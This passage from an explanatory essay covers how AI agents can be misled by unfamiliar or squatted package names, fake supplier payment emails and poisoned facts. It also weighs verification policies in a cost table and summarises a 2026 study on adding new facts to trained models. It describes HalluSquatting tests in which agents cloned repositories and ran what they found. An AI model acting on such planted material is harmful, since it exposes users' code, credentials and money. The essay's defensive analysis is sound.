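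The cutoff may not fully explain the error. Anthropic gave early August 2025 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than six months after the inauguration. If the other Claude 4.6 model had a similar cutoff, its training text covered the event, but the larger amount of older text probably outweighed that coverage. The error would then be of the same kind as naming an earlier Winter Olympics host as the latest.

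A false claim about who holds a post is more dangerous when it comes with a request for money than when it causes an embarrassing error in a summary, such as naming the wrong president. If an email announces that a supplier has a new finance director and new bank details, the agent should confirm this through contact details the company had before the email arrived, because the sender controls any phone number in the email.

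### The cost to honest newcomers

Many of these safeguards treat new things as suspicious, although most new things are legitimate. A start-up's first package has few users and often only one maintainer, so a program like the one Raj and Sahu built may flag it just as it would an attacker's package.

If agents avoid new packages, they will keep choosing established competitors, and the new packages will never gain the users that would make them look trustworthy. This also hurts programmers, who often need an agent for work on recent software. An agent that refuses to use anything released in the past three months would be useless for much of that work.

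An agent can use stricter checks when more is at stake. Suppose that completing a genuine request is worth 1, and that 16% of unrecognised names are fake, as in the earlier example. A check subtracts 0.05 from that value and passes 95% of real names and 2% of fake ones. A second check is equally good and independent of the first. The table shows the average value of each policy for four sizes of loss from acting on a fake.

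| Loss from a fake | Trust the user | One check | Two checks | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 50 | −7.16 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −159.16 | −2.45 | 0.59 | 0 |

When little is at stake, such as when the user wants a slogan for the new product, the agent should trust the user. If the possible loss is 1, a single check is worth making. At 50 or more, the agent should make two. If the loss is 1,000 and only one check is available, refusing is better than going ahead. An honest newcomer therefore faces strict checks only when its product could do serious damage.

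These results depend on the checks being independent. If an attacker wrote both pages the agent consults, the second check adds nothing. The approval rates are also invented, and a real check would probably approve fewer new products than established ones.

Agents can also misjudge the risk of an action such as cloning a repository. Cloning only copies files, but in the HalluSquatting tests, agents went on to read those files and run what they found. How strictly an agent checks material should depend on everything it could do with that material afterwards, and on which passwords it can reach.

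Newcomers can make the checks faster. A start-up can publish its exact package and account names on its own site, link to them from the first day, and register the names that models are likely to guess. The checks would then take an agent a few seconds, so being new would put the start-up at little disadvantage.

### Updating the model itself

Developers could also reduce the number of things an agent does not recognise by updating models more often. Suppose a model comes out four months after its cutoff and people use it for a year. Its knowledge is ten months old on average over that year, and a fact with a half-life of 24 months has a 25% chance of having changed by that age. With monthly updates released one month after their cutoffs, the average age would fall to a month and a half and the chance to about 4%.

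Full retraining every month would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to add facts to a model that is already trained. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with made-up events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and World Cups. These events could not have been in any model's training data, and they didn't contradict what the models had already learned.

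In the main experiment, the researchers added 542 facts about 29 events to three small models. GPT-4.1 wrote 210 news articles about the events and thousands of practice questions that paired good answers with bad ones. The bad answers included outdated facts, made-up claims and unnecessary refusals. Some questions had no known answer, to train the models to decline such questions. The researchers compared this method, called SYNAPSE, with leaving the models unchanged and with putting the facts in the prompt.

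| Model | Facts in the prompt | Facts added by training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 79% |

The first column averages two ways of using the prompt. Training helped most with questions about an event's consequences. Using the prompt worked better for recalling a single fact, with about 91% correct. When the best prompt method was right and the trained Llama, OLMo or Gemma model was wrong, the answer was a number, such as a typhoon's exact wind speed, 64% of the time. Also giving the trained models ten retrieved facts removed these errors and produced the best results overall.

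This matters for security because package names, addresses and version numbers also have to be exact. Zheng and colleagues didn't test them, but a model that learns a typhoon's effects and misremembers its wind speed might also learn what Pellworth does and misremember its package name, so the agent would still have to look up the name.

Adding facts also had side effects. Llama's score on a test of knowledge about less famous subjects fell from 33% to 27% when the researchers trained it on the new events alone, and to 31% when they mixed in ordinary training examples. They also asked 258 questions that the models should have declined, such as questions about other events in the same years. With the mixed training, Llama and Gemma declined more of these, but OLMo's score fell from 77% to 66%. A model trained on September's launches could therefore become more willing to guess about October's.

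Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, although the decline nearly stopped between 542 and 1,536 facts. PyPI alone has far more than 1,536 packages. The study also started with facts that people had checked, while a developer who updates a model every week would have to decide which of that week's reports are true. An invented disease or fake product could enter the weights before anyone exposed it, and would then be harder to remove than a bad search result.

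A model's knowledge will end before its release no matter how often developers update it, so an attacker can pick a tool that launched after the latest update. Monthly updates would make the attack less profitable by shortening the time each squatted name is useful. But tools launched in the past few weeks would remain exposed, and those are often the tools people ask their agents to install.
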